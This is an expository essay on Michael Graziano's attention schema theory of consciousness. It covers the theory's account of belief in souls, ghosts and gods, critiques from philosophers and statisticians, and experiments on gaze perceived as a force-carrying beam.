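# Michael Graziano on souls, spirits and machine minds

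## The brain's model of its own attention

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, developed attention schema theory to explain why people believe they have conscious experience. Someone who looks at an apple can report its colour and shape. Most people will also say that they have an experience of seeing it, something inside them with no obvious weight or moving parts. Graziano proposes that the brain keeps a rough working model of its own attention, and that people who describe this experience are describing what the model contains. He has since applied the idea to belief in souls and spirits, and to machines.

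Graziano turned to consciousness in 2008, after about ten years studying how the brain handles the space around the body and roughly another ten on how it controls movement, according to a profile in Princeton Alumni Weekly. He first attempted a theory in *God, Soul, Mind, Brain* (2010), a book for general readers. Other neuroscientists pressed him for a peer-reviewed version, which he wrote with the Princeton psychologist Sabine Kastner. Their paper, *Human consciousness and its relationship to social neuroscience* (2011), proposed that awareness is the brain's perceptual model of attention. *Consciousness and the Social Brain* (2013) expanded the theory for lay and academic readers. *Rethinking Consciousness* (2019) extended it to artificial consciousness and the copying of minds into computers, according to the blurb on Bookman Bookstore's website.

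### Attention and awareness

In ordinary speech the two words overlap, and the theory depends on keeping them apart.

In *The attention schema theory* (2015), Graziano and Webb describe attention as a competition among signals. The senses deliver far more information than the brain can process in depth, so signals that represent different things suppress one another. The winning signal grows stronger and has more influence over memory, decisions and movement. In what psychologists call bottom-up attention, a signal wins because of its intensity, as a sudden flash can. In top-down attention, a person's current goal biases the competition, so someone looking for a red folder notices red things. Graziano and Webb use "attention" for the whole process, including its simplest forms. Graziano points out in *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness* (2014) that even a crab's eye sharpens the border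 between dark and light at the expense of other signals. Physiologists can record all of these processes from neurons.

Awareness is the subjective experience that people say they have of something. Researchers usually measure it by asking people whether they saw something, such as a dot, or were guessing. The answer can differ from what the brain has processed. Patients with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the visual cortex, deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, yet they do much better than chance when made to guess about objects there. Graziano's theory concerns the awareness these patients have lost. He describes attention as "something the brain does" and awareness as "something the brain knows".

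### Why a brain would model its attention

Control engineers have found that a controller works better if it contains a model of the thing it controls. Graziano's standard example is the arm. To reach for a cup, the motor system has to choose muscle forces that suit the arm's current position. The brain therefore maintains a body schema, a simplified and constantly updated model of the body. If something bumps the hand towards the cup and the schema doesn't register the change, the person overreaches and may knock the cup over. A person can still move an arm that is numb and out of sight, but only badly.

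The body schema is crude. It covers the arm's surface and position but leaves out the bones, tendons and blood vessels, so it depicts an empty shell that moves like an arm, which could not physically exist. It is also prone to error. If you put a hand under a table, your sense of where it is begins to drift within about half a minute. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber one in sync, and the person comes to feel that the rubber hand is theirs.

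Graziano and Webb argue that attention sets the brain the same kind of problem. A loud noise can pull attention off its target, much as a passer-by can knock an elbow, and top-down signals can only bring it back well if the brain has some record of where it has gone. So the brain should have an attention schema, a simplified model of attention that it uses to predict and control attention. They call this "almost certain", which seems a little strong. A thermostat controls a room's temperature tolerably well without a model of the room, and Graziano and Webb mention that an animal could learn to reach by trial and error. But simple feedback does worst when the thing being controlled changes quickly and has many possible targets, as attention does, so the engineering argument still makes it reasonable to look for an attention schema.

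A model of attention could have other uses. A dieter who knows how attention works will stay away from the dessert tray, and a person on safari who can tell that a lion is attending to them will know to get back in the car.

### The apple

When a person attends to an apple, the signals that represent it have outcompeted other signals in the brain. The person could report from these signals alone that the apple is round and red, but they contain no information about experience.

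In Graziano and Webb's account, the brain of a person looking at an apple links three bodies of information: a visual model of the apple (V), a model of the self that includes the person's body and location (S), and the attention schema (A), which describes the relation between the other two. With only S and V, the person could say that there is a self and that there is an apple, but linking them with A lets the person say "I am aware of the apple".

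People say they are "aware" of an apple, rather than that their visual cortex is boosting its apple signals, because the attention schema contains no information about neurons, just as the body schema contains none about tendons. To steer attention, the brain needs information about what attention is on and what is likely to follow, and details of synaptic chemistry would only slow it down. Without those details, the model describes a self that mentally takes hold of an apple, by no visible means, and can then act on it. Graziano and Webb compare this with colour. An apple reflects a messy spectrum of light, the visual system reduces the spectrum to "red", and people then report redness as a plain property of the apple. They think awareness is likewise the brain's simplified version of the physical process of attention.

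Graziano's argument rests on the premise that people can report only what their brains hold information about. For example, *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024) notes that nobody can describe the intricate pattern of blood flow in their own brain by introspection because, as far as anyone knows, the brain does not encode that pattern in a form that reaches thought and speech. So having experience cannot fully explain why people say they have it, because the experience must first be turned into neural information. Theories that treat experience as an extra product of the brain rarely explain how that product affects neurons, and Graziano regards this as a second gap, as serious as the first.

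If experience is a brain process, as some philosophers hold, it can affect other brain processes, including those that produce our reports about it. Graziano could accept this and still argue that such a report is only as accurate as the model it is based on, and that the brain's models are always simplifications.

To work out what the brain's model represents, Graziano uses the method a scientist would use to show that the body schema represents the body. The thing modelled must be able to affect neurons, roughly resemble what people describe, and change when their descriptions change. Attention meets all three criteria fairly well. It is a physical process, it singles out one item and makes it available for action, and people who say they missed a road sign had almost certainly not attended to it. Graziano discusses two other candidates in the same paper, the integration of information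 across the brain and the "global workspace", a pool of strongly boosted information that many brain systems can use. He ends by suggesting that attention, integration and the global workspace are partial descriptions of one process.

### Two meanings of consciousness

In *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019) distinguish two senses of "consciousness". I-consciousness, with *i* for information, is the selected information that the brain boosts and processes. M-consciousness, with *m* for mysterious, is the extra essence that people believe accompanies that information. In their view, i-consciousness exists and engineers could probably build it, while m-consciousness is the brain's sketchy picture of i-consciousness, much as a map is a sketchy picture of a city.

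The distinction addresses what the philosopher David Chalmers in 1995 named the hard problem, the question of why brain processes come with subjective experience at all. Chalmers contrasted it with the "easy" problem of how the brain puts together the content of consciousness, which is easy only in the sense that ordinary neuroscience can make progress on it. Graziano and colleagues hold that m-consciousness does not exist as people picture it. So instead of trying to show how neurons produce it, they ask why brains build a model that leads people to believe in it.

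This puts Graziano close to illusionism, the view that experience, understood as something beyond physical processing, only seems to exist. He accepts the label somewhat reluctantly, because "illusion" suggests to most people that nothing is there. In his theory, the model is a useful depiction of something real, so he prefers the word "caricature". Graziano and colleagues say that "somebody is home" in a conscious person, though that person is slightly misled about their own nature.

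### Other people's attention

The theory began as a claim about social life. In Graziano and Kastner's example, Abel watches Bill, who is looking at a coffee cup. The cup has won a competition within Bill's visual system. Abel has no access to that process, but knowing about it would help him predict what Bill will do next, so his brain builds a simple model in which awareness is present, located in Bill, and directed at the cup. Graziano and Kastner then suppose that Abel and Bill are the same person. Abel uses the same machinery to attribute awareness of the cup to himself as he does to attribute it to Bill, but with richer data.

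If so, the same parts of the brain should be active in both cases. Graziano's main candidate is the temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear. It becomes active when people work out what somebody else believes, and damage there can cause severe hemispatial neglect, in which patients lose awareness of one side of space. They may draw a clock with all the numbers crowded onto the right half, yet flinch from a ball that comes from the left. In *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one’s own and others’ attention* (2021), Guterstam, Bio and colleagues had people read stories in which they or someone else directed attention to an object, either by choice or because something drew it. The researchers could tell which kind of attention a story described from activity in the reader's left temporoparietal junction. This suggests that the brain represents more about attention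 than where somebody's eyes point.

Christian, Nastase and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Monitoring Attention in Self and Others*. They scanned 28 volunteers who focused on their own breathing for five minutes at a time and pressed a button whenever they noticed that their minds had wandered. In another condition, the volunteers watched a video of a man meditating and pressed the button when they thought his mind had wandered. As a control, they counted their own breaths or the man's and pressed the button at every fifth one. In the three seconds before a press, judging attention produced more brain activity than counting did. The areas active for self and other overlapped in places including the right temporoparietal junction. Activity was weaker overall when people judged the actor, and its peak within that junction was lower down. Christian and colleagues write that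 the two patterns are "clearly not identical".

This is only moderately encouraging for the theory, because two processes can use the same patch of cortex without using the same model. The button press also marks a deliberate judgement about attention, while the attention schema is supposed to run automatically.

### When attention and awareness come apart

Awareness and attention normally go together but occasionally separate, as expected if awareness is a model of attention. Similarly, the felt position of an arm sometimes differs from its real position. A cue can direct a blindsight patient's attention to a spot in the blind field and improve performance there, though the patient reports seeing nothing. In people with ordinary vision, a picture shown too briefly to notice can still draw attention.

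The theory also predicts that without awareness, attention should still work but the brain should control it less well. Graziano and Webb cite a 1997 experiment by McCormick in which a cue appeared on one side of a screen and the target usually followed on the other. People who noticed the cue could shift their attention to the side where the target was likely to appear. When they did not notice it, their attention stayed stuck on the cue's side and they performed worse.

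Tsushima and colleagues found something similar in 2006. Their subjects had to identify letters in the centre of a screen while dots moved at the edge. The dots distracted them most when the motion was too faint to notice. When they could see the motion, they could keep it from interfering. In 2016 Webb, Kean and Graziano added that attention to a stimulus is less stable over time when the person is unaware of it.

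Surprisingly, an invisible distraction does more harm than a visible one. According to the theory, this is because the brain has no record that its attention has strayed, so it makes no correction. But there is a simpler possible explanation. The brain has to detect a distraction before it can suppress it, and motion too faint to notice may also be too faint to trigger suppression. In that case, the brain lacks information about the dots, and a model of attention isn't needed to explain the result. Graziano and Webb claim only that the pattern is "highly suggestive", and Graziano and Kastner had said that none of their own earlier evidence was conclusive.

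Researchers still disagree about the reverse case, awareness without attention. *Conscious experience and emotion*, a paper from February 2026, has as a main hypothesis that consciousness requires attention, and attributes apparent counterexamples to misread data. But a large study reported on The Transmitter's *Attention* page, a listing of neuroscience news, suggests that people can perceive some visual information without paying direct attention to it. Graziano and Webb thought such cases unlikely but possible, since the brain might mistakenly attach its model of attention to the wrong item. If the cases turned out to be common, this explanation would be less convincing, because a model that often represented attention where there was none would be of little help in controlling it.

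*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026), which uses Graziano's theory as a worked example, separates two inferences. The first is that the brain has an attention schema because it needs one to control attention. The second is that the information in that schema is the same information that underlies people's judgements that they are aware. The first inference gets the theory only "part of the way", because a brain could have an excellent attention schema that had nothing to do with what its owner says about experience. The experiments on cues and dots bear mostly on the first inference, so even a clean result from them would not establish the second.

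## From a model of attention to souls, ghosts and gods

Graziano was explaining spirits before he had a theory of consciousness. Kelly (2014), in *Unpacking the toolkit of human consciousness*, quotes him as saying that his 2010 book traced human spirituality to the habit of attributing awareness to objects and empty spaces. He returned to the subject in "Some Spiritual Matters", a chapter of his 2013 book. In the abstract of his 2014 paper on evolution, Graziano adds plants, rocks, rivers and the whole universe to the list of things that people have thought aware, but the paper itself hardly argues the point. Most of the reasoning is in articles from 2019 and 2020. Put together, it has four premises:

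1. Whatever people claim about minds rests on information that their brains have built. People could therefore believe in souls whether or not souls exist.
2. The brain's model of attention leaves out mechanism, so it depicts someone who experiences things but has no physical parts. This would explain the soul.
3. People readily apply the model to others, including puppets, objects and empty space. This would explain gods, spirits in nature and the feeling of an unseen presence.
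4. The model depicts mind as fluid and energy-like, so mind seems able to leave the body and outlive it. This would explain ghosts and the afterlife.

### Beliefs and the information behind them

In *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, Graziano (2019) describes a girl pretending to be a puppy. Her brain holds the information "I'm a puppy" along with a great deal that contradicts it, such as the sight of her hands and the memory of eating breakfast with a spoon. He then imagines rewriting all the contradictory information, including the knowledge that she is playing a game, so that she is sure she is a puppy. If someone told her that puppies don't understand English, she might follow the argument and still feel like a puppy. Graziano thinks people can likewise accept his theory of consciousness intellectually while their automatic models go on depicting an essence inside them.

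The premise that beliefs rest on information in the brain is hard to deny, but it applies to true beliefs too, including the girl's earlier belief that she was a girl, so it can't show that any particular belief is false. It also doesn't show where the information comes from. A child may believe in souls because of a built-in model of attention, or because a parent described souls to them.

Graziano (2020), in *Consciousness and the attention schema*, treats much ghost mythology as a cultural elaboration of a deeper model, which he thinks most mammals and birds also have. If so, the model alone isn't enough to produce a belief in spirits, since crows presumably don't believe in them. Language and culture must also contribute a good deal.

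### Why missing detail should look like a soul

The philosopher François Kammerer found a gap in the next step. The attention schema contains no information about neurons, but that doesn't mean it represents attention as non-physical. So why don't people regard consciousness as a thing whose weight and size they simply don't know?

Graziano answers with an example from touch. When somebody taps you on the shoulder, your brain builds a model of the tap's location, pressure and duration. The model contains nothing about taste, and you don't conclude that the tap has an undiscovered flavour, because taste doesn't apply to it. Similarly, he argues, weight and texture don't apply to the mind as the attention schema depicts it. The schema does include a rough location inside the body, so the mind it depicts resembles a ghost, which has a location but hardly any other physical attributes.

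This explains why few people wonder what their experience weighs, but it doesn't quite explain why many insist that experience couldn't be physical. Graziano's comparison with colour is awkward for the same reason. The brain's model of red leaves out the physics of light, but nobody concludes that a red apple contains a spirit. Missing detail seems to make things appear simple, and something more is needed to explain belief in a soul. The most likely explanation is that the attention schema depicts an agent, and a thing that understands and chooses with no visible parts to do it with is much odder than a colour.

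### A puppet named Kevin

Graziano sometimes brings a large orangutan puppet named Kevin to his talks and voices it by ventriloquism. In an essay excerpted by Gizmodo, he describes a routine in which Kevin heckles him, claiming to be conscious despite having no brain and asking what that means for the theory. Everyone in the audience knows the puppet's head is empty, but Graziano writes that they all automatically project awareness onto it. According to Kelly, he thinks people attribute consciousness to each other, and to themselves, in the same way.

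A reader wrote to Princeton Alumni Weekly to object that they had never thought a puppet was aware, not even Charlie McCarthy, the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen's famous dummy. Graziano can accept that, because in his vocabulary people "intuit" something when their brains have built an automatic model of it, and "think" it when higher cognition takes up the information. The audience could intuit that Kevin is aware without thinking so. But the distinction makes his claim harder to check, because the people it describes may sincerely deny it.

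Kevin also supports a narrower claim than Graziano needs. The puppet has eyes, a voice and bad jokes, so it offers nearly every cue that a real person would, whereas a river offers few and empty space none. To cover such cases, Graziano and colleagues propose that people have a "hair trigger" for attributing consciousness, because doing so is so useful socially that doing it too often does less harm than doing it too rarely.

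The setting can help trigger a belief that a supernatural force is present. Endeavors' *Welcome to the Mind Club* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Kurt Gray and his team dimmed the lights, played creepy music and rigged a picture frame to fall off the wall. Many participants became convinced that a supernatural force was in the room.

The audience doesn't leave the show believing in Kevin, the puppet, but a worshipper's belief in a god can last a lifetime and withstand a lot of reflection. Automatic attribution might start such a belief, but it probably needs teaching and ritual to last.

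### Mind as a fluid

The idea that people picture mind as a fluid sounds the most fanciful part of the argument, and Graziano defends it in the most detail. Graziano (2019), in *Attributing Awareness to Others*, imagines a machine that has to predict what a man will do in a room with a doughnut on a table, a puddle on the floor and a phone on a dim shelf. He gives the machine a head start: it already has a prior probability for each action, based on what people generally do and what this man believes and wants. Say there is a 30% chance that he will eat the doughnut. The machine still doesn't know when he might do it, so it estimates C, the amount of attention he is giving the doughnut, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then calculates:

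P(action) = C × P(prior)

If C is 0.1, the chance that he will go for the doughnut is 3%. If his attention peaks at 1, the chance rises to 30%.

The machine can't observe attention directly, so it has to estimate C from clues such as where the man is looking, how conspicuous the doughnut is and how much else is competing for his attention. When the phone rings, C for the phone jumps and C for the other objects falls, so he becomes less likely to reach for the doughnut and more likely to step in the puddle. His attention also takes perhaps half a second to move on.

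Graziano points out that the machine has in effect given the man an invisible substance, which he calls Substance C. It flows out of the man, mostly through the eyes, and moves a little slowly. Its supply is limited, like water from a hose, so spraying more on one object leaves less for the others. It also lets the man act on whatever it reaches. Graziano suggests that people are prediction machines of this sort. He and his colleagues connect the same picture of mind with the evil eye, telekinesis and "animal magnetism", a living force that Franz Mesmer, in the eighteenth century, believed let people influence one another.

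The thought experiment gives good reason to think such a model would be useful, but experiments are needed to show whether brains use one. The step from the arithmetic to the fluid also involves some poetic licence. A household budget is limited too, and spending more on rent leaves less for food, but that doesn't lead people to picture money as a fluid.

Even if people do picture mind as a fluid, they needn't expect it to outlast the body. Substance C has a source inside the man, and it could stop flowing when he dies, as water stops when you turn off a tap. To believe in an afterlife, people must also assume that the fluid can continue without its source. Graziano and colleagues link flow to survival only tentatively, writing that the mind of folk belief can often survive death "perhaps because of its ability to flow out of the body".

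Endeavors reports that participants in a study by Gray's lab attributed more mind after death to a person who had died of ALS, which ruins the body, than to a person who had died of Alzheimer's. They seemed to assume that the mind stayed as it had last been. The idea of the mind as an escaping fluid gives no obvious reason to expect this. People seem instead to keep using their model of a particular person after that person dies, which takes memory as well as an attention schema.

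Out-of-body experiences may fill part of the gap. *But AST really is illusionism*, Susan Blackmore's commentary on Graziano's work, notes that stimulating the temporoparietal junction can bring them on. Blackmore, a psychologist and former parapsychologist who became a sceptic, thinks the attention schema may help explain why people come away sure that their consciousness left the body, when only the brain's models of body, attention and self had changed. To people who have had such an experience, or who trust someone who has, it looks like direct evidence that a mind can exist without a body.

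### Older theories of religious belief

Psychologists and anthropologists had proposed much of this before Graziano. Stewart Guthrie argued in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993) that religion is a form of anthropomorphism, seeing human qualities in things that aren't human. Perception involves guesswork, and a hiker is safer mistaking a boulder for a bear than the reverse. Justin Barrett then proposed that people have a mental system for detecting agents that reacts too easily, for example to a rustle in the grass.

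Together, these theories already include most of Graziano's hair-trigger idea. But they explain why people suspect that someone is there more fully than they explain what people think that someone's mind is like. A burglar would account for a noise in the night as well as a ghost would. The attention schema could fill this gap, because it represents the intruder's mind as invisible, without working parts and aware of you.

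In *Religion Explained* (2001), Pascal Boyer asked why some supernatural ideas spread when others don't. He argued that people remember concepts that break one or two of their ordinary expectations and respect the rest. A ghost walks through walls, but it still sees, remembers and bears grudges. Boyer thinks ghosts are memorable partly because people expect a person to have a solid body. But if the brain always depicts minds as ghostly, as Graziano argues, a ghost should seem fairly ordinary. Both could be right if people find it strange that a ghost has no solid body but find its mind ordinary. Boyer's theory also better explains why people tell stories about ghosts, since they have little reason to talk about a model that everyone already has.

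Paul Bloom's view is the closest to Graziano's. In *Descartes' Baby* (2004), he argued for intuitive dualism, the idea that people naturally think of mind and body as separate. On his account, people understand physical objects with one mental system and other people's minds with another, so they find it easy to imagine a soul without a body. Graziano instead traces the idea of a soul to the contents of a single model. His account explains more fully why the mind seems to flow and push. Kammerer's question is easier to answer on Bloom's account, because the contrast with solid objects gives people a reason to regard minds as non-physical.

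Most distinctively, Graziano also applies the explanation to the believer. On his theory, the same model that people use to find a spirit in a river leads them to report experiences of their own.

### Experience among the spirits

Graziano and colleagues list three properties that they think everyone's automatic model gives to a mind:

1. It holds information by having a subjective experience of it.
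2. It is a fluid substance, usually located inside a person, that can flow out towards whatever the person is attending to.
3. It has a kind of energy, which moves the body and sometimes acts directly on other things.

Graziano and colleagues write that a typical medieval European would have been certain of this whole picture. Experiments later discredited the fluid and the energy. Benjamin Franklin tested mesmerism and found no such force, and the psychologists Titchener, in 1898, and Coover, in 1913, tested the power of a stare and found none. Scientists kept the idea of subjective experience, however, and many now study how the brain produces it. Graziano and colleagues think this makes no more sense than asking how the brain produces beams that stream from the eyes. They conclude that the hard problem belongs in the same category as auras, souls and spirits.

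The history doesn't fully support this grouping. Scientists gave up on mind beams because they looked for effects and found none. Experience hasn't failed a test like that, and Graziano and colleagues say it may be impossible to test because it has no specific effect on an outside object. They say this is why belief in experience has lasted, but the belief would also have lasted if it were true. The case against experience therefore has to rest on the explanation of why people believe in it.

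### Explaining a belief and explaining it away

In *The science of consciousness must escape the religious dark ages*, Graziano draws an analogy with God. He thinks social, psychological and evolutionary factors explain, in outline, why so many people believe in God. A theologian might object that this explains the belief but not God. Graziano replies that the belief is what scientists can observe, and that a real deity would add nothing to the explanation. Princeton Alumni Weekly retells another of his examples, about a man who was certain that he had a squirrel in his head. A scientist would need to explain why the man was certain, but not how a squirrel got into his head.

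Calling something redundant is weaker than showing that it doesn't exist. Barrett, a practising Christian, has asked whether a good scientific account of why he thinks his wife loves him should make him stop believing it. The answer depends mainly on whether the explanation would work just as well if the belief were false. An explanation of why someone sees an apple normally includes an apple, but Graziano's explanation of belief in God doesn't include God. If he is right, the fact that many people sense a divine presence is not much evidence that there is one. Believers can still offer other arguments, or hold that God arranged for brains to work this way.

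The squirrel is an easier case because a scan of the man's head would settle it. Survival after death is more like the squirrel than like God in this respect. *The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated* argues that conscious experience depends on a functioning brain and must end when the brain stops. That argument doesn't rely on any explanation of why people believe in souls.

Graziano meets much more resistance when he applies the same reasoning to experience. He told Kelly that people congratulate him on explaining how brains claim to have magic inside them, then complain that he hasn't explained "the actual magic".

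Chalmers has put the complaint most sharply. In a 2018 paper he encouraged researchers to work on the "meta-problem", his name for the question of why people think there is a hard problem. But he also argued that experience exists, because people sometimes feel pain and nobody would if it did not. This points to a difference from the case of God, who could seem to be present while being absent. It is much harder to say what it would mean for a pain to seem to hurt without hurting.

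Graziano replies that brains produce certainty as well. In the 2020 "standard model" paper, he and his colleagues give two reasons why people are so sure of their experience. People can't switch off the model that describes it, and source monitoring, the process by which the brain distinguishes real things from imagined ones, marks the model's content as real. Source monitoring can go badly wrong, as when people are certain of false memories. So Graziano and his colleagues regard "I know I have experience because I'm having it now" as circular. Someone on Chalmers's side could answer that every argument has to start somewhere, and that "I am in pain" is a better starting point than most. More data may not settle this, because Graziano counts only people's reports of pain as data, while Chalmers also counts the pain itself.

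Graziano's 2019 reply also addresses narrower questions from Chalmers about the theory. Chalmers asked why the relevant model should be of attention rather than of mental representation in general. Graziano answers that reports of experience correlate with attention, whereas the brain represents many things that people never report experiencing. Chalmers also asked whether awareness is the attention schema itself or the thing that the schema describes. Graziano concedes that the theory "does not easily pin down" what awareness is, and says that it is an engineering theory of how a machine comes to make claims. This is a significant concession, because if the theory explains only the claims, it needs a further argument to show that they are false.

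### Caricature or illusion

Blackmore (2019), in *Review of Rethinking Consciousness*, accepts Graziano's general conclusion but objects to how he presents it. She says that the theory is plainly a form of illusionism and regrets that he plays this down because he thinks the word is "the kiss of death for a theory". She also criticizes him for complaining that global workspace theory doesn't explain how experience gets "attached" to information, since by his own account experience isn't something that can be attached to anything.

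In her later commentary, Blackmore points out that dictionaries usually define an illusion as something that is not what it seems, which is how Graziano and colleagues describe m-consciousness. She would also stop calling i-consciousness a kind of consciousness. The label may lead readers to think that people already experience the information in the global workspace before the attention schema has modelled it. Her blunter version has some appeal, since *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* notes that a world without phenomenal properties, the felt qualities of experience, is simpler, and that illusionism would eliminate the hard problem.

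Graziano avoids the word "illusion" partly because it suggests that nothing is there. People also hear it as a fault that they would be better off without, whereas he thinks the attention schema normally works well. And it invites the question of who is experiencing the illusion, which he regards as a trap. He prefers "caricature", which implies a distortion that serves some purpose. He compares our situation to living for years with a picture of your own house on the wall and never noticing that it shows your house. He calls both i-consciousness and m-consciousness "consciousness" to make it plain that one depicts the other. His position seems not to have changed much since. According to PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, the summary of a 2026 podcast interview, he accepts that the theory belongs to the illusionist tradition but still dislikes the word "illusion".

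In his 2024 paper, Graziano considers a stronger form of illusionism, in which the brain's model of experience represents nothing. He doubts this, because brains would be unlikely to evolve to use energy on such a model, and because people in almost every culture seem to have much the same one. This makes experience less like God than his analogy suggests. On his theory, people come to believe in a god by applying the model where there is no attention for it to describe, but when they apply it to themselves, it describes attention they actually have.

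But a caricature has to resemble its subject. Awareness resembles attention in being selective, having a target and affecting what a person does next. None of these features is the hurt in a pain. If the model adds the hurt, "illusion" is a fair word for it and Blackmore is right. If it doesn't, Graziano still has to say which feature of attention the hurt caricatures.

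## What experiments show about how people picture minds

Graziano's explanation of spirits depends on people picturing attention as something that leaves a person and acts on the world. Few adults would say they believe this, so he and his colleagues have looked for signs of this picture in tasks that don't seem to be about minds, such as guessing when a paper tube will fall over.

### The paper tube

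*Implicit model of other people's visual attention as an invisible, force-carrying beam* (Guterstam, Kean and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 157 people watched an online video of an actor tilting two paper tubes to the same angle. One tube fell and the other rocked back upright. Each person then saw a picture of a tube standing on a table, with a man's face to one side looking at it. They had to tilt a line on the screen to the angle at which they thought the tube would topple. The tube vanished as soon as they began, so that they couldn't solve the problem by lining up its corners.

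If people treat gaze as a push, they should expect the tube to lean further towards the face before it falls, since the gaze would help to hold it up, and to fall sooner when it leans away. For each participant, the researchers took the average angle towards the face and subtracted the average angle away from it. They excluded ten people who had misunderstood the task or given extreme answers. Among the remaining 147, the difference averaged 0.64 degrees, on a typical tipping angle of 17.7 degrees. If gaze had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about six times in a thousand (P = 0.006). With a blindfold over the man's eyes, the difference was 0.15 degrees, too small to distinguish from zero. A real force with the same effect on a paper tube would be about a hundredth of a newton, like a breeze you can barely feel.

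None of the participants guessed what the experiment was about. Fifteen thought the face had affected their answers, but they said only that it was distracting or had probably influenced them in some way they couldn't identify.

Three smaller experiments in the laboratory followed.

| Experiment | People analysed | Face | Difference (degrees) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, online | 147 | Looking at the tube | 0.64 | 0.006 |
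| | | Blindfolded | 0.15 | 0.479 |
| 2, laboratory | 25 | Looking at the tube | 0.67 | 0.037 |
| | | Turned away | −0.26 | 0.290 |
| 3, first group | 15 | Looking at the tube | 0.63 | 0.029 |
| | | Blindfolded | 0.18 | 0.459 |
| 3, second group | 15 | Looking past the tube at the wall | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| | | Blindfolded | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 4, laboratory | 17 | Looking at a "concrete" tube | 0.11 | 0.553 |

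The second experiment addressed the possibility that open eyes simply attract more looks than a blindfold does. Both faces now had open eyes, and an eye tracker showed that participants kept their own eyes on the area around the tube 99% of the time in either case. In the third, all participants saw the same pictures, but the researchers told one group that the man was checking the colour of the tube and the other that he was checking the colour of the wall behind it. In the fourth, they told participants that the tube was concrete and weighed more than ten pounds. A faint push wouldn't move such a tube, but an optical illusion that made lines look tilted should still have worked.

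The pattern matches the theory's prediction, but the statistics are weaker than they look in the table. The researchers tested each condition against zero and reported no direct test of whether the conditions differed. The blogger Neuroskeptic raised this, and also thought it was a little lucky to find such a small effect again in such small groups. Guterstam replied that the team had predicted an effect when the eyes were open and none when they were covered, and had tested both predictions. He argued that the two conditions could differ significantly even if neither prediction held.

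The statistician Andrew Gelman sided with the critics in this exchange in *The issue of how to report the statistics* (2019). He praised Guterstam for engaging but thought he had confused a real effect with a statistically significant one. Two results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold even when the underlying effects are much the same.

The published averages and standard errors (a standard error measures how much an average would vary from sample to sample) allow a rough check. A gap normally has to be about two standard errors wide to count as significant. If people's scores with and without the blindfold were unrelated, the gap in the first experiment would be about 1.6 standard errors. The evidence could be stronger than that, since the same people did both and those who scored high on one may well have scored high on the other. The comparison with the face turned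 away, again assuming unrelated scores, gives a gap of about 2.4 standard errors. But the two groups who heard different stories about Kevin differ by only about one standard error. That comparison matters most to the theory, because it separates what a person is attending to from where their eyes point. So there is fair evidence that a face looking at the tube affects people's judgements, but not much that Kevin's attention is the cause.

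Gelman also warned against assuming that an average effect applies to everyone. The standard error in the online experiment implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.8 degrees, more than four times the average effect. Many participants' scores probably went in the opposite direction.

### What people say about vision

Psychologists use the term extramission for the belief that vision works by something leaving the eyes. The Psychologist's *Our brains "see" beams of motion emanating from people's faces* (2021) traces the belief to the Greek philosopher Empedocles, who wrote in the fifth century BC of an invisible fire beaming from the eye. Jean Piaget found it in most of the children he questioned. In the 1990s, Gerald Winer, Jane Cottrell and their colleagues reported that more than half of American college students held it.

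Guterstam and colleagues couldn't reproduce that last result. They asked 724 people about vision, including those who had done the online tube task, and 656 gave answers clear enough to classify. Sixteen said that vision works only by something going out of the eye and 18 said that something goes both ways, a total of 34 people, or about 5%. Even that may overstate how many believe in mental beams, because some of the 34 gave answers that sound more like half-remembered science lessons. A common explanation was that light bounces off the eye, and one person described a reflector inside it that sends the light back out to the object.

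The researchers admit they can't easily explain the discrepancy. Teaching about optics may have improved since the 1990s, and people who sign up for online studies may be unusual, though belief was low at every level of education in their sample. They suspect that the wording of the questions matters most. People know the Earth goes round the Sun but will agree that the Sun seems to cross the sky, so their answer depends on which they think you are asking about. This explanation is plausible for the first question, which asked people to explain how eyesight works. It is less plausible for the second, which asked whether they "intuitively" thought of something leaving the eye or entering it, since anyone who intuitively pictured eye beams while knowing better had a chance to say so.

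The low figure doesn't refute the idea of a model below the level of stated belief. When the researchers removed the believers from the tube data, the difference stayed at 0.64 degrees. Visual illusions also persist despite what people know, as when a stick half in water looks bent to people who understand refraction. But the argument now depends almost entirely on the tube experiment. Part of the case for a hidden model was that it would explain why so many educated people believe in eye beams, and if only one in twenty do, there is much less to explain.

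Hardly anyone in this sample believed in extramission, which also makes it harder to trace belief in souls to the model of attention. Of all the beliefs that Graziano traces to that model, extramission is the closest to what the model is meant to contain, yet belief in souls is far more common. Graziano could answer that schools teach children how the eye works but don't teach them that they have no soul. That seems right, but it means that which intuitions become beliefs depends largely on teaching.

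### Gaze as movement

The researchers then looked for signs of the beam in brain activity. For *Other people's gaze encoded as implied motion in the human brain* (2020), Guterstam, Wilterson and colleagues scanned 32 volunteers, who sometimes watched dots drift left or right and sometimes saw a still cartoon of a face looking at a tree. The team trained a computer program to tell from brain activity alone which way the dots were moving. They then used the program to predict which way the face was looking from the activity recorded during the cartoons. Nothing in the cartoons moved, so the program could succeed only if seeing a leftward gaze produced activity somewhat like that for leftward motion.

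The program succeeded by a small margin. Guessing would give 50%. In right MT+, a region specialised for visual motion, the program was correct 53.5% of the time when the face had open eyes and 49.7% when it wore a blindfold. The figures were 55.0% and 47.6% in part of the right temporoparietal junction, and 52.4% and 48.5% on the left. This time the researchers compared open and covered eyes directly, and all three differences were significant. However, about a third of the largest gap comes from the blindfold figure falling below chance, which the theory does not predict.

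Görner, Ramezanpour and colleagues offered another explanation in a letter to the same journal. Brain areas that process motion respond to a still photograph of a running animal because the viewer expects it to move. Someone who sees a face turned towards an object may likewise expect the person to reach for it or walk to it. In that case, the scans picked up an expected action, and the idea of beams isn't needed to explain them.

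Guterstam and Graziano, in *Reply to Görner et al* (2020), thought this less likely, since the cartoon showed only a head and their behavioural experiments had tied the effect to what the head was said to be attending to. But they accepted that their results didn't rule it out. They wrote that all their experiments so far were correlational, and that the way to settle the matter was to add a motion signal and see whether it changed what people thought about someone's attention.

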